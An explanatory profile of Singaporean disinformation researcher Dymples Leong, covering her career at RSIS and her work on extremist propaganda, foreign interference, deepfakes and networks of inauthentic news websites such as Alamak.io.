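# Dymples Leong: Disinformation Researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Singapore

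## Who is Dymples Leong, and what is her post at RSIS?

Dymples Leong is a researcher in Singapore who studies disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread to deceive people. She is an Associate Research Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). RSIS is a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University, and Leong works on the think-tank side. She has written for RSIS since 2015, at first on extremist recruitment and later on foreign interference and deepfakes (video, audio or images made or altered with AI to appear real). She and Benjamin Ang, the head of CENS, have also investigated websites that pose as Singaporean news outlets.

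RSIS's *Centre Staff*, as it stood on 23 July 2026, lists Leong as one of two Associate Research Fellows among ten people. This is the latest dated record of her post, and there is no sign that it has changed since. In the same month, RSIS published *DRUMS 2025* (2026), a conference report that Leong edited with her colleague Gulizar Haciyakupoglu. Her RSIS profile, *Ms Dymples Leong*, is a less reliable guide to her current post because RSIS last updated it on 23 November 2023.

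### Education and career

Leong holds a Bachelor of Business from the University of Newcastle in Australia, where she majored in marketing and management. It is the only degree RSIS mentions. The earliest publication RSIS lists for her is *Why ISIS Appeals to Muslim Women in Western Countries* (RSIS, 2015), a commentary on Islamic State propaganda dated 10 June. She was then a Research Analyst, and still held that title in October 2016, when she wrote about a Google offshoot's attempt to use targeted advertising against violent extremism (Leong, 2016).

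She next appears as a Senior Analyst in an undated author biography at International Policy Digest. The biography probably dates from about 22 May 2018, when the outlet published her article *Targeted Advertising* (Leong, 2018). RSIS still called her a senior analyst in March 2020, in its notice of *Battling COVID-19, One TikTok Challenge at a Time* (Leong, 2020). The first dated use of her present title, Associate Research Fellow, is from 11 March 2023, with *Deepfakes and Disinformation Pose a Growing Threat in Asia* (Leong, 2023), so she was promoted between those two dates.

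Leong seems to have joined RSIS in 2015, but this is an inference, since her RSIS profile gives no joining date. The school's annual review, *A Review of 2025*, lists her among the staff who received a Long Service Award. It has three groups of recipients and three lengths of service, 25, 15 and 10 years. Leong is in the third group, with six colleagues, so her award is apparently for ten years. That would mean she joined in about 2015, the year of her first commentary.

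The same review has several entries for another Leong at RSIS, Leong Chan-Hoong, who writes on multiculturalism and co-edited the book *Cohesive Societies, Resilient Futures*. A search for the surname alone will return work by both.

### Her fields, and the terms they use

The RSIS staff list and Leong's profile both give her areas of expertise as behavioural insights and policy, the influence of social media and technology, and strategic communications. (Behavioural insights are findings about how people actually make decisions, which governments use to design policy. Strategic communications is the planned use of messages to serve an organisation's or a state's aims.) The biography at the top of her profile describes her interests somewhat differently, listing disinformation, influence campaigns, social media and strategic communications.

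Disinformation, the subject for which she is now best known, is missing from her formal areas of expertise, probably because the list is old. Her older biography at International Policy Digest also starts with behavioural insights, and it includes online radicalisation instead of disinformation, which fits what she was writing in 2015 and 2016. The list of expertise seems to date from that period, while the sentence on her research focus reflects her later work. She has combined the earlier and later interests at least once, in a September 2017 talk at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, another Singapore graduate school, on what behavioural insights and technology could offer against misinformation.

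Neither RSIS nor International Policy Digest traces this work to her marketing degree in describing her, so the connection would be a guess. Still, marketing and her research both involve persuasion, and she wrote about targeted advertising in 2016 and 2018.

Her field has no settled vocabulary, and several of its terms overlap. Disinformation and misinformation differ only in intent. In October 2026, the fact-checking team at the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported an example of disinformation in *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026). The team found close to 400 social media posts that blamed Singapore for a fall in Indonesia's stock market or described a secret meeting that never took place. The posts drew nearly 12 million views. Some came from accounts that appeared to be working together, which is relevant to classifying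 them as disinformation because investigators can't determine intent from a single post and have to infer it from behaviour.

Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive. *The Fake News Crisis* (Carson, 2021), a policy brief on lessons for Australia from the Asia-Pacific, gives the example of false claims about coronavirus treatments that people passed on innocently. A claim can start as disinformation, when somebody invents it to deceive, and become misinformation when a worried relative forwards it.

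Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or coercive action by a foreign actor to affect another country's politics or society. It is defined by the actor's conduct, and the content need not be false. An ambassador who publishes a newspaper article under their own name is trying to influence readers openly, which is ordinary diplomacy. Russia's purchase of political advertisements on social media during the 2016 US presidential election is a standard example of interference. Leong and two colleagues discuss it in a working paper, *A Review of Anti-Misinformation/Disinformation Measures and Actions Taken by Governments* (Zhang, Leong and Tan, 2025). They also note a US Senate committee's finding that paid advertisements were not key to the Russian effort.

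The Singapore government uses the term "hostile information campaign" for a coordinated effort, usually by a foreign actor, to harm a country through manipulated information. A possible case arose in June 2026, when Singapore ordered social media platforms to block 14 posts that targeted the country's Indian community (Garekar, 2026, *Fighting disinformation and false narratives*). The posts made inflammatory claims about Singapore's cultural diversity. *Disinformation campaigns out of China* (Zachariah, 2026) attributes material of this kind to independent content creators in China.

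If those creators were working alone, perhaps for clicks, the posts were hostile and foreign but not much of a campaign. Fang (2026), the head of a strategic consultancy, writes more generally in the commentary *Threat of influence operations in Singapore is undefined but ever present* that the origins and motive of such posts are hard to discern. Much of Leong's work involves the same difficulty. It is usually easier to show that content is false, or that a website is fake, than to show who is behind it and why.

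### RSIS and CENS

RSIS began in 1996 as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies. Tony Tan, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and defence minister, launched it and now chairs its board. In 2007 it was renamed after S. Rajaratnam, the country's first foreign minister. It teaches master's and doctoral students, and 160 students received master's degrees in 2025. It also runs five research centres and three research programmes, on subjects ranging from terrorism to relations between religions, and has long educated senior officers of the Singapore Armed Forces.

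CENS, one of the five centres, dates from 1 April 2006. It has described its purpose as raising the intellectual capital "invested in strategising national security". It now covers cybersecurity, disinformation, online harms, foreign and economic interference, radicalisation, social resilience and how new technologies affect all of these. RSIS says the centre looks at them especially from the perspective of small states and non-Western regions. This sets it apart, because much of the best-known work in the field concerns Russia, the United States and Europe.

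Ang leads the centre, with Damien Cheong as his deputy. According to GovWare's conference biography, *Benjamin Ang*, he was a lawyer, a network administrator and a chief information officer before his academic career, and since joining CENS he has testified before Singapore's Select Committee on Online Falsehoods.

The centre mostly publishes short pieces aimed at policy. RSIS's *Research Programmes at CENS* lists 28 separate works for 2025, on subjects as varied as undersea cables, scam compounds, internet memes in the India-Pakistan conflict, and AI in nuclear decision-making. Leong co-wrote two of them, a June commentary with Ang on an inauthentic news site and the December working paper with Xue Zhang and Sean Tan.

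Much of the centre's other work is organising courses and conferences. In April 2025 it ran the sixteenth Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior National Security Officers, a week-long course on the risks of emerging technology, and in October it held DRUMS, its annual conference on disinformation. CENS staff have also taken part in United Nations discussions on cybersecurity.

### Ties to government, and what they imply

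RSIS belongs to a university but has close ties to the Singapore government, most clearly through its board of governors. RSIS gives the board the power to set the school's academic and policy research objectives, review its activities, and approve its plans and budgets. Four of the fifteen members listed in the 2025 review are permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in Singapore's ministries. They come from foreign affairs, defence, home affairs and the Prime Minister's Office. A fifth member advises a strategy unit in the Prime Minister's Office. The others include foreign academics, business executives and RSIS's own leaders, so officials are an influential minority.

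CENS itself has worked closely with the National Security Coordination Secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office, according to an undated and evidently older notice from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies announcing a visit by a CENS team. It is harder to establish how close the two are today. The permanent secretary for national security and intelligence coordination, a post in the same office, sits on the RSIS board. Leo Yip held that post until 1 December 2025 and Chan Heng Kee has held it since. Both men are RSIS governors.

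People also move between government and RSIS. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman worked for many years in the Ministry of Home Affairs and the National Security Coordination Secretariat before he joined the school, according to RSIS's *Mr Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman*. He is the first author of the policy report *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* (Abdul Rahman, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues, 2020), which he wrote with Haciyakupoglu, Ang, Leong, Jennifer Yang and Teo Yi-Ling.

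CENS staff have also lectured at the staff colleges of the armed forces and of the Home Team, Singapore's name for its police and other home affairs agencies. Leong was a trainer on a Home Team command course in September 2023.

Officials are a large part of her audience, though she also writes for newspapers and news sites such as The Straits Times, Channel NewsAsia and The Diplomat. Her centre teaches security officers, and her school answers to a board that includes four permanent secretaries. A researcher in that position will tend to study questions that a government finds useful.

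In the 2025 working paper, for example, Zhang and colleagues compare how China, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Malaysia have responded to online falsehoods, and sort the responses into legislation, task forces and public education. They then draw lessons for making Singapore's own law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), work better. They suggest more explicit and consistent communication with the public, through more channels, and more teaching of fact-checking in schools.

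The authors acknowledge that critics accuse governments of using such laws to suppress free speech and advance propaganda, but they explicitly place the merits of any country's legislation outside the scope of their study. That is a legitimate choice, though readers who want to know how POFMA has affected public debate in Singapore will need another source.

There is no evidence that officials have shaped any of Leong's findings. The institutional facts make a milder influence plausible, on which questions get asked. This matters more for her recommendations about a Singapore law, where who is making them and for whom deserves some attention, than for her website investigations with Ang. Those investigations use domain registrations and other public records, which an outsider can check regardless of where Leong and Ang work.

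RSIS prints a disclaimer on its publications, including the conference report that Leong co-edited, saying that "the authors' views are their own" and do not represent the school's official position. A commentary by Leong therefore expresses her views and those of any co-authors, and a journalist would be wrong to quote it as the view of RSIS, let alone of the Singapore government. The disclaimer doesn't show whether the work is independent, because it covers only responsibility for the conclusions and not who chose the topic or approved the budget.

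## What did she write about between 2015 and 2023?

Most of Leong's writing from these years is short. Her RSIS profile lists seven commentaries, five policy reports, twelve op-eds and two book chapters for the period, some of them with co-authors.

### Extremists and the platforms they used

In her first commentary for RSIS, in June 2015, Leong asked why some 550 women from Western countries had reportedly left for Iraq and Syria to join Islamic State. Many of these women were educated and middle class, which she took as evidence against the common belief that recruits come mainly from poor backgrounds. She attributed part of the appeal to discrimination at home and part to the group's claim that it was defending Sunni Muslims and building a state for them, a project that newcomers could join. Recruiters also offered sisterhood, adventure and some of the comforts of Western life, including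 takeaway dinners, which the group showed off on Twitter.

How to counter this propaganda was less clear. She wrote that many young women still believed it after hearing how Islamic State treated women, and that governments were poorly placed to persuade people who distrusted them. She preferred to rely on religious leaders, parents (especially mothers) and disillusioned women who had returned from Syria. Deleting accounts would reduce recruiters' reach but might push them into closed forums, where they would be harder to track.

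In RSIS's *Telegram and IS* (2015), Leong explained what had drawn Islamic State to the messaging app Telegram. It had encrypted chats with self-deleting messages, automated accounts (bots) that could spread propaganda in several languages, and channels that broadcast to an unlimited audience. Telegram blocked 164 channels linked to the group after the Paris attacks of November 2015, but supporters opened new channels as soon as the old ones closed, and one replacement quickly gained up to 500 followers.

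Some governments wanted a "back door" into encrypted messages. Leong understood why, but warned that hackers could use it too. She ended by asking where to draw the line between privacy and security, but didn't propose an answer. Leong (2016) reworked the piece for newspapers after the January 2016 attacks in Jakarta. In the Philippine version, the Inquirer's *Telegram's secret chats, bots boon for ISIS* (2016), she conceded that there was no easy answer.

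RSIS published her commentary on live video in July 2016, weeks after Larossi Abballa attacked a French police commander and his partner and broadcast it on Facebook Live. Facebook relied on users to report violent posts and removed them within 24 hours of a report. This works badly for live video, which people have already watched by the time anybody reports it. Facebook was considering AI tools to classify broadcasts as they ran. Leong expected such measures to limit how far a video spread, but not to deter attackers. She also mentioned the concern that others would imitate Abballa, and in 2019 the gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch streamed his attack on Facebook.

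She was more hopeful about advertising. *Targeted Advertising for CVE* (2016), her RSIS commentary on countering violent extremism (CVE), is about the Redirect Method, a project from the Google offshoot Jigsaw. Jigsaw drew up a list of 1,700 search terms that an Islamic State sympathiser might type into Google. Anyone who searched for one of them saw an advertisement alongside the results, often phrased as a neutral question such as "What is life like there?" Clicking on it led to a playlist of YouTube videos that undercut the group's claims. Leong liked that Jigsaw used existing videos instead of making new ones, and that it didn't scold people in its advertisements.

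The eight-week pilot drew more than 320,000 people, who watched up to 500,000 minutes of video, or about a minute and a half each. Leong called the early results promising, though small, and noted that the method might drive its audience towards encrypted channels. The figures measure how much people watched, but not whether anyone changed their mind about Islamic State.

By 2018 Leong was writing about targeted advertising as a threat. The political-data firm Cambridge Analytica had collected data on 87 million Facebook users without permission, allegedly to build psychological profiles for political campaigns. Advertisers ordinarily choose an audience by traits such as age, sex or taste in music. With behavioural microtargeting, they also use people's online activity, such as the pages they like, to predict which message will persuade them. Leong gave the example of a gun-rights campaign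 that shows anxious people a picture of a burglary and outgoing people a picture of a family hunting trip.

Her main worry was that nobody outside the target audience sees a microtargeted message, so nobody rebuts it. A campaign could send a conspiracy theory about one ethnic group only to the people most likely to believe it. She acknowledged that the effects of microtargeting are hard to measure, and relatively small where researchers have measured them. This makes the article more careful than much of the commentary on Cambridge Analytica at the time. She also proposed moderate remedies: European-style rules on consent and data use, industry guidelines for advertisers, and public education.

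### False news and foreign interference

Leong's first long study of false news was *Countering Fake News* (Haciyakupoglu, Hui and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how governments were responding to the problem. Its five authors were Gulizar Haciyakupoglu, Jennifer Yang Hui, V. S. Suguna, Leong and Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, although RSIS's web page for the study leaves out Suguna. Governments were mostly turning to new laws, some to hold technology companies and individuals accountable for false stories and others to curb automated accounts. The authors thought it too early to judge the effect of these laws. They recommended combining legislation with preparation before elections, fact-checking and crisis communication when a false story breaks, and media literacy in the long run.

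In March and April 2020, RSIS published three reports on foreign interference with Leong among the authors. The earliest joint report, *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia*, addresses the difficulty of defining interference when every country tries to influence others. Abdul Rahman and colleagues count an act as interference only if a foreign state or group carries it out with hostile intent and by covert, deceptive means. They class aid, trade, television and open advertising as influence, which governments generally tolerate. But influence can become interference if the foreign actor later exploits the relationships it has built through it.

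One of their Singaporean cases is the Eastern Sun, an English-language daily. In 1964 the businessman Aw Kow took a large loan from officials of a Communist intelligence service in Hong Kong to set it up, and agreed that the paper would follow principles set by the foreign state. According to the report, Aw admitted this, and the paper closed when its editorial staff resigned. The account relies heavily on a Singapore government statement from 1971. The Eastern Sun counts as interference because its funding was hidden and came with conditions.

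The definition fits some of the report's other cases less well. In 2015 China's ambassador to Malaysia told ethnic Chinese Malaysians in Kuala Lumpur that China would "not sit idly by" if anyone infringed its national interests or the rights of its citizens. Abdul Rahman and colleagues include this among cases of diplomats accused of interference. The ambassador's words were provocative, but he spoke openly. The authors say that there are many grey areas and that countries will disagree about what counts as interference.

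They mainly recommend that each state define the "red lines" that foreign actors must not cross and watch for breaches. If a government labels too many activities as interference, it can damage trade and diplomatic relations, and its own citizens may conclude that it is restricting free speech. The report also cites activists who fear that governments will use the charge against local critics. But a government that is too lax, for instance by allowing foreign donations to political parties, gives foreign actors a way to interfere.

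In April, RSIS published *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference*, by the same six authors. They recommend that a government first work out what the foreign actor wants and where its own society is vulnerable, and set clear goals. It should then set up a task force, and only after that counter particular tactics where necessary. They again warn against mistaking a foreign entity's legitimate activity for interference.

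Leong (2020) wrote the third report, *Securing Elections and Beyond*, alone. It drew lessons for Singapore from Canada's 2019 federal election. She recommended that Singapore consider heavier regulation of social media platforms, a protocol for serious incidents during an election, a task force on election threats, cybersecurity help for the major parties, and efforts to make citizens more aware of the problem. She also thought new laws might be needed to restrict foreign actors in Singapore's politics, and wanted public agencies to define foreign interference clearly and briefly.

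The Canadian arrangements have lasted. The Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* describes an incident protocol and a threats task force at work in the 2025 election. Singapore passed the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act in 2021. The Ministry of Home Affairs explained the bill on a web page, *Foreign Interference*, which recommends Leong's April 2020 RSIS report as further reading, so officials evidently knew of the work. The report probably didn't give them the idea, because K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, had already called for laws against foreign interference in September 2019.

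The act also covers cases that fall short of the 2020 reports' definition of interference. iTiger's *As GE2025 looms, would Singaporeans know foreign interference if we see it?*, a repost of a 2025 commentary, gives the example of four members of one of Singapore's richest families. The authorities designated them "politically significant persons" because they belonged to a Chinese political advisory body. The authorities stressed that the four had done nothing egregious, and the commentary treats the designation as a precaution.

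### Pandemic messages, K-pop fans and data brokers

Nine of the twelve op-eds on Leong's profile date from 2020, and several are about uses of social media that she seems to have welcomed. Her 2015 commentary discussed Telegram as a propaganda channel, but in *Telegram, the Powerful COVID-19 Choice of Communications by Many Governments* (Leong, 2020), she described it as "a vital tool for governments" against the flood of false and confusing claims about the pandemic. She had already written about TikTok challenges as a way to spread health advice. She also wrote twice about K-pop fans who took over hashtags for social causes, though according to one headline the fans "have Blind Spots". In November she described the Milk Tea Alliance, a loose online movement of young activists in Thailand, Hong Kong and Taiwan, as a force to be reckoned with.

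These subjects complicate her work on interference. Thousands of fans posting the same hashtag at once can look much like a hostile information campaign. *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* acknowledges that the public may struggle to tell such campaigns from genuine debate. Under the report's definition, the posts would count as interference only if a foreign actor was secretly behind them.

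Leong's other pieces from 2020 were more closely about security. She asked whether national security was a good reason to ban TikTok. She and Teo Yi-Ling wrote about data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, as a weakness in national security. With Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, she wrote about how technological rivalry between the United States and China affects Southeast Asia. Her profile also lists an RSIS commentary of 24 November 2020, *Artificial Intelligence: Sustaining Singapore's AI Ambitions*, and an August 2023 report on how countries screen foreign investment, which is outside her usual subjects. She may have had co-authors on either one, because the profile names none for RSIS's own publications, even for reports with six authors.

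Channel NewsAsia published four of the twelve op-eds and The Diplomat three. The rest went to East Asia Forum, the Lowy Institute's The Interpreter, The ASEAN Post, China Hands and International Policy Digest. Her biographies also list The Straits Times, the New Straits Times, TODAY and the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. She has published much less academic work. She contributed a chapter on social media to *How to Prepare for the Next Pandemic* (World Scientific, 2021) and another on deepfakes to a Routledge book in 2022. International Policy Digest also credits her with a co-authored article in the Asian Journal of Pacific Affairs, but her RSIS profile lists no journal articles.

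### Deepfakes

"Deep fakes and Disinformation in Asia" (Leong, 2022) is her most substantial academic work on AI. It is a chapter on pages 23 to 49 of *Deep Fake: Algorithms and Society*, edited by Michael Filimowicz and published by Routledge. The chapter is easy to miss in a catalogue because RSIS has swapped its title with the book's.

According to the chapter's abstract, Leong examines how influence campaigns have used deepfakes, both globally and in Asia. She considers Asia especially exposed because its populations are multi-ethnic and multi-religious. In her 2018 article on microtargeting, she raised a similar concern about messages that set one ethnic group against another. A forged video of a religious leader insulting another faith, say, could do harm within hours, even if the leader denied it the same day.

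According to the description of the book as a whole, video is a special case because photographs and film have traditionally worked as evidence: light from a real scene physically produced them. Deep learning, the AI technique behind deepfakes, can produce an equally realistic image without such a scene. A fake can therefore do harm beyond the people it deceives, since viewers may also come to doubt genuine footage.

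The chapter also covers shallowfakes, which are videos manipulated with ordinary editing, for example by slowing a speech down so that the speaker sounds drunk. Including them was sensible because they cost almost nothing to make and a detector that looks for traces of AI will not catch them. The abstract mentions possible remedies for both kinds of fake but doesn't name them, and it doesn't identify the Asian cases.

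A year later, in The Diplomat, Leong wrote about the companies that sell deepfakes. She argued that the growing commercialisation of deepfakes would "bring new challenges to the Asia-Pacific's information space". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reproduces a passage that appears to come from this article. According to the passage, an influence campaign with limited impact mattered because it drew attention to the number of firms now offering high-quality deepfakes as a service. Their customers mostly wanted entertainment or training videos, such as clips for human resources departments, but anyone running an influence operation could use the same services, with or without state backing.

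If commercial services are the source, the companies that run them may be able to control what gets made, and the passage raises the moderation of these services as a concern. Unlike a social network, which can act only after someone uploads a video, a deepfake company can turn a customer away before the video exists. But a determined customer can go to a less careful company or use software that runs on their own computer.

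The Diplomat's *deepfakes* page lists articles by other writers. In one, Asha Hemrajani called China's new rules on deepfakes the most comprehensive in the world and asked whether the rest of Asia should follow. Another, by Zohaib Altaf and Nimra Javed, is about the threat that sexual deepfakes pose to women in India and Pakistan. It would be easy to overlook this harm in a discussion centred on influence campaigns, because it can occur without a foreign actor or an election.

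Leong predicted that commercial use of synthetic media would keep growing, making deepfakes easier for people running influence operations to obtain. CNBC's *Deepfakes in an election year* (2024) reports that Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, found ten times as many deepfakes worldwide in 2023 as in 2022. In the Asia-Pacific, the number rose by 1,530%, or about sixteenfold.

These figures need care because an identity-checking company's count mainly measures fraud. A percentage rise is also hard to interpret without the starting number, which may have been very small. Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, repeats the regional figure and adds a rise of 4,500% in the Philippines. It also gives Vietnam the region's highest increase in deepfake fraud, at 25.3%, which can't be right if the region as a whole rose by 1,530%. The 25.3% is more likely Vietnam's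 share of the region's cases.

Singapore's best-known early case was a fraud as well. Kimberly Lim reported in *Singapore PM Lee warns of ‘very convincing’ deepfakes ‘spreading disinformation’* on a fake video in which Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, appeared to endorse cryptocurrency. Lee and his deputy, Lawrence Wong, warned the public about fakes of themselves. The video was apparently meant to take people's money rather than change their politics. Leong was right that convincing fakes would become easy to obtain, but criminals seem to have used them at least as much as the influence operators she was most concerned about.

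The evidence on elections is more mixed. Simon Chesterman of AI Singapore, a national AI programme, told CNBC in March 2024 that Asia's regulation, technology and education were not ready for election deepfakes. South Korea held National Assembly elections the following month, and Seungmin (Helen) Lee wrote in The Diplomat that the country had limited the effect of deepfakes on them. One election can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the outcome depends on how a country prepares as well as on how many fakes circulate. All of this evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, so it doesn't show whether deepfakes affected the Asian elections of 2025 and 2026.

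## What did her investigations of inauthentic news sites find?

Leong and Ang found two networks of websites that posed as news outlets from Singapore and nearby countries. One network had strong links to a public relations company in Shanghai. They also found a separate site, Alamak.io, which had links to Russia, but they could not work out who owned it. They did not find that anyone had used these sites for a hostile information campaign against Singapore.

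They published these findings just after the government acted on the same sites. On 22 October 2024, Singapore ordered internet providers to block ten websites. In a commentary dated the next day, *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could Be a Threat to Singapore*, Ang and Leong (2024) supported the order and said their team had already been watching dozens of such sites. RSIS published their two policy reports on 25 October.

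All ten blocked sites appear in those reports. This overlap is not fully independent confirmation, because the government and the researchers both relied on earlier work by Mandiant, a cybersecurity company owned by Google, and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

### How the method is supposed to work

An inauthentic news site poses as an independent or local outlet while hiding who runs it or where it is run from. The operator gives it a local-sounding name and fills it with ordinary stories about business, films or food. Most of the stories are copied, so the operator doesn't have to pay writers. Because the stories are harmless and often accurate, readers have little reason to be suspicious, and search engines index the site as news.

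The operator then runs the same stories on dozens of sites. A careful reader who looks for a second source will find one without realising it belongs to the same network. Ang and Leong connect this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times.

Once the sites look credible, the operator can plant a false story among the real ones. A news aggregator may pick it up, or fake accounts may push it on social media, and after a few reposts readers can no longer see where it started. This is called information laundering, which means passing a claim through intermediaries to hide its origin and make it look more credible. In *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy*, Ang and Leong (2024) give the example of Yala News, a fringe site for Middle Eastern readers that ran articles originating with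 Sputnik, a Russian state-backed outlet. Readers who distrust Sputnik might accept its stories when they appear on Yala News.

Ang told The Straits Times that public relations companies maintain networks of such sites and publish price lists, so a client can pay to have a story posted on 100 sites (Chia and Yeo, 2024, *How 10 blocked websites masquerade as authentic Singapore news sites*). The usual customer seems to be a business that wants publicity. For instance, the company Venus DAO announced that more than 100 media outlets had promoted it, and its list included two of the sites that Singapore later blocked.

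The full sequence has happened in other countries. In Singapore, Ang and Leong documented the early part (the copied stories and the repetition) but no planted story that had reached a wide audience.

### The Haixun and SeaPRwire networks

In *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites and the Risk of Hostile Information Campaigns*, Ang and Leong (2024) examined five sites that they linked to Shanghai Haixun Technology, a public relations company. Two posed as Singaporean and the others as Indonesian, Malaysian and Turkish. Several had names close to those of real newspapers. Zaobaodaily.com resembles the address of Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's largest Chinese-language daily, and jakartapost.org resembles that of The Jakarta Post. Ang and Leong found no real news site with a name like singaporeinfomap.com, but Chia and Yeo recognised it as the name of a defunct government portal from the early days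 of the internet.

All five sites shared an IP address (the number that identifies a server on the internet) that traced back to Hong Kong. The two Singaporean domain names were both registered on 30 June 2020, nomination day for Singapore's general election, though the researchers say they have no evidence that the timing was deliberate.

The best evidence is the sites' images, some of which came from a server registered to Shanghai Haixun that shared an IP address with the company's own websites. Ang and Leong also found spreadsheets on the image servers that listed the sites using their content, including both Singaporean sites. Unrelated websites are unlikely to appear together on a publicity company's distribution list, though they often share an IP address by accident.

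Much of the content was advertising, and commercial articles made up 64% of the content found on malaydaily.org. Other articles praised Chinese technology, criticised American foreign policy or attacked Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman and critic of the Communist Party. In 2022, Mandiant had described a wider network of 72 sites linked to Haixun, and it regarded such articles as part of a campaign to promote China's political interests.

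To their credit, Ang and Leong also offer an innocent explanation, though it makes their report less dramatic. A company in Shanghai that needs cheap news might copy Chinese state media in bulk, and the result would be critical of the United States even if no one had planned a campaign. They don't choose between the two explanations. They argue that the sites would mislead readers either way, because a China Daily article looks like local opinion on a supposedly Singaporean site.

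The case against the SeaPRwire network is weaker. SeaPRwire distributes press releases, and Ang and Leong concentrate on three of its sites, voasg.com, todayinsg.com and singaporeera.com. The report's summary lists four sites, including only todayinsg.com from these three, but the body of the report links them all to the same network. The three sites were created on the same day, 16 June 2022, and shared an IP address. Ang and Leong hardly needed these technical clues to connect them, because the sites' home pages openly stated that they belonged to SeaPRwire's media network.

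SeaPRwire did obscure its own identity. Its website gave a Singapore location, but the authors did not find the company in the country's business register, and its advertisement on the freelance marketplace Fiverr gave its location as China. Two different people appeared as its chief operating officer.

SeaPRwire's link to foreign influence campaigns is through its partner Times Newswire, which Mandiant, the Citizen Lab and South Korea's intelligence service had all connected to networks of inauthentic sites. The partnership is a reason to look harder at SeaPRwire, but it doesn't establish that SeaPRwire took part in a campaign. Commercial articles made up 74% of the content on singaporeera.com.

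### Alamak.io and the S.U.R.E. checklist

Alamak.io takes its name from a word that Singaporeans and Malaysians use to express shock or dismay. Ang and Leong examined the site using S.U.R.E., a checklist that Singapore's National Library Board teaches in schools and workplaces. The letters stand for Source (who wrote this, and are they trustworthy?), Understand (is it fact or opinion?), Research (do other sources agree?) and Evaluate (is it biased?). They also compared visitor estimates for Alamak.io and three established Singaporean sites, which they looked up in November 2023 on the analytics service Similarweb.

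| Site | Monthly visits | Owner | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothership | 7.4 million | Bridgewater Holdings | Named |
| The Independent | 1.2 million | The Independent News & Media | Named |
| The Online Citizen | 212,100 | Terry Xu | Named |
| Alamak.io | 2,700 | Not disclosed | Mostly not named |

Mothership had more than 2,700 times as many visits as Alamak.io. The estimate for The Online Citizen may understate its usual audience because, according to the paper, its latest article at the time was from 4 September 2023.

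The comparison shows that the S.U.R.E. checklist immediately flags a site full of conspiracy theories but can miss one that mostly rewrites accurate local news. Such a site passes nearly every step because its stories are mainly factual, not obviously biased, and confirmed by other sources. Alamak.io failed only the checks on ownership and authorship. Ang and Leong stress that anonymous ownership doesn't make a website suspicious by itself, so they treated it as a reason to investigate further.

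They traced Alamak.io's IP address to Johvi, a town in Estonia. The site had earlier used an address in Germany. The Estonian address also served the website of 5+1 Media, a Russian communications agency. According to the agency's website, graduates and teachers of a university run by Russia's foreign ministry founded it in 2018. Alamak.io carried no advertisements and didn't ask for subscriptions, so it had no visible source of income.

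The few signed articles were all by Nikolay Kudashev, then Russia's ambassador to Singapore. The report gives their number as four in one place and five in another. The longer list includes an article from 8 May 2024, which the authors may have added after their first count. Official Russian accounts on X shared the articles and attributed them to Kudashev, so there is little doubt that he wrote them.

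Russian ambassador Kudashev signed the articles, so the articles themselves were open diplomacy rather than interference. Alamak.io was deceptive because it looked like a small Singaporean news site and gave readers no way of knowing who had chosen to publish his views.

Ang and Leong also thought that AI had written many of the unsigned articles. They ran the text through a detector called ZeroGPT, and the four articles they name scored 97 or 98%. They call this strong evidence, but it is weaker than the scores suggest. They don't give the detector's error rate or report testing it on articles from the other three sites. A score of 98% also doesn't mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the article, because detectors sometimes mistake human writing for a machine's, and short news stories are formulaic.

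The conclusion may well still be right. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Ten Inauthentic Websites Blocked for Potential Threat* (2024) also concludes that AI tools probably wrote most of the site's articles, though it doesn't explain how investigators could tell. Even if AI did write them, plenty of honest publishers use it too, so the site's hidden ownership is better evidence of deception.

### The return as Asianews.io

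On 5 June, Leong and Ang (2025) reported in *Blocked but Not Gone* that Alamak.io seemed to have come back as Asianews.io. The new site was created on 25 October 2024, three days after the block. It covered Southeast Asia more broadly and carried articles from the old site, including the ambassador's. Its oldest article was dated 30 March 2023, well before the site existed. Leong and Ang call that "a dead giveaway of its inauthenticity", although any publisher that moves its archive to a new address will have articles older than the site.

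RSIS's *Annex* to the commentary sets out the technical evidence. Both sites used the same IP address, which is weak evidence on its own because hosting companies often put many unrelated customers on one server. The Alamak.io report contains a similar warning. A language school in Singapore that nobody suspects of wrongdoing used the same nameservers (the machines that direct visitors to a website's address) as Alamak.io.

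The two sites also had the same ID for Yandex Metrika, a Russian service that counts a website's visitors. This is much stronger evidence, because a site owner normally gets an ID from their own account and puts it in the site's code. A stranger might have copied the ID along with the old site's pages, but would also have had to end up on the same server within three days of the block. It is far more likely that the same people ran both sites.

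The evidence about who those people were is weaker. The main link to 5+1 Media is the shared server, and the agency sells website development, so it may have built or hosted Alamak.io for a client. Chia and Yeo found that the domain was registered in Russia, which fits a Russian operator but doesn't identify one. Leong and Ang don't claim to know who the owner is. They found nothing on Asianews.io that was hostile to Singapore or seemed to break its laws.

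### The government's case for blocking

The Ministry of Home Affairs made a similar argument in October 2024 but was more certain about who was responsible. It said "foreign actors" had set up all ten sites, but did not name them. It also said most of the sites had ties to networks that had run campaigns in other countries. It told reporters that the ten sites had not been used in a campaign against Singapore.

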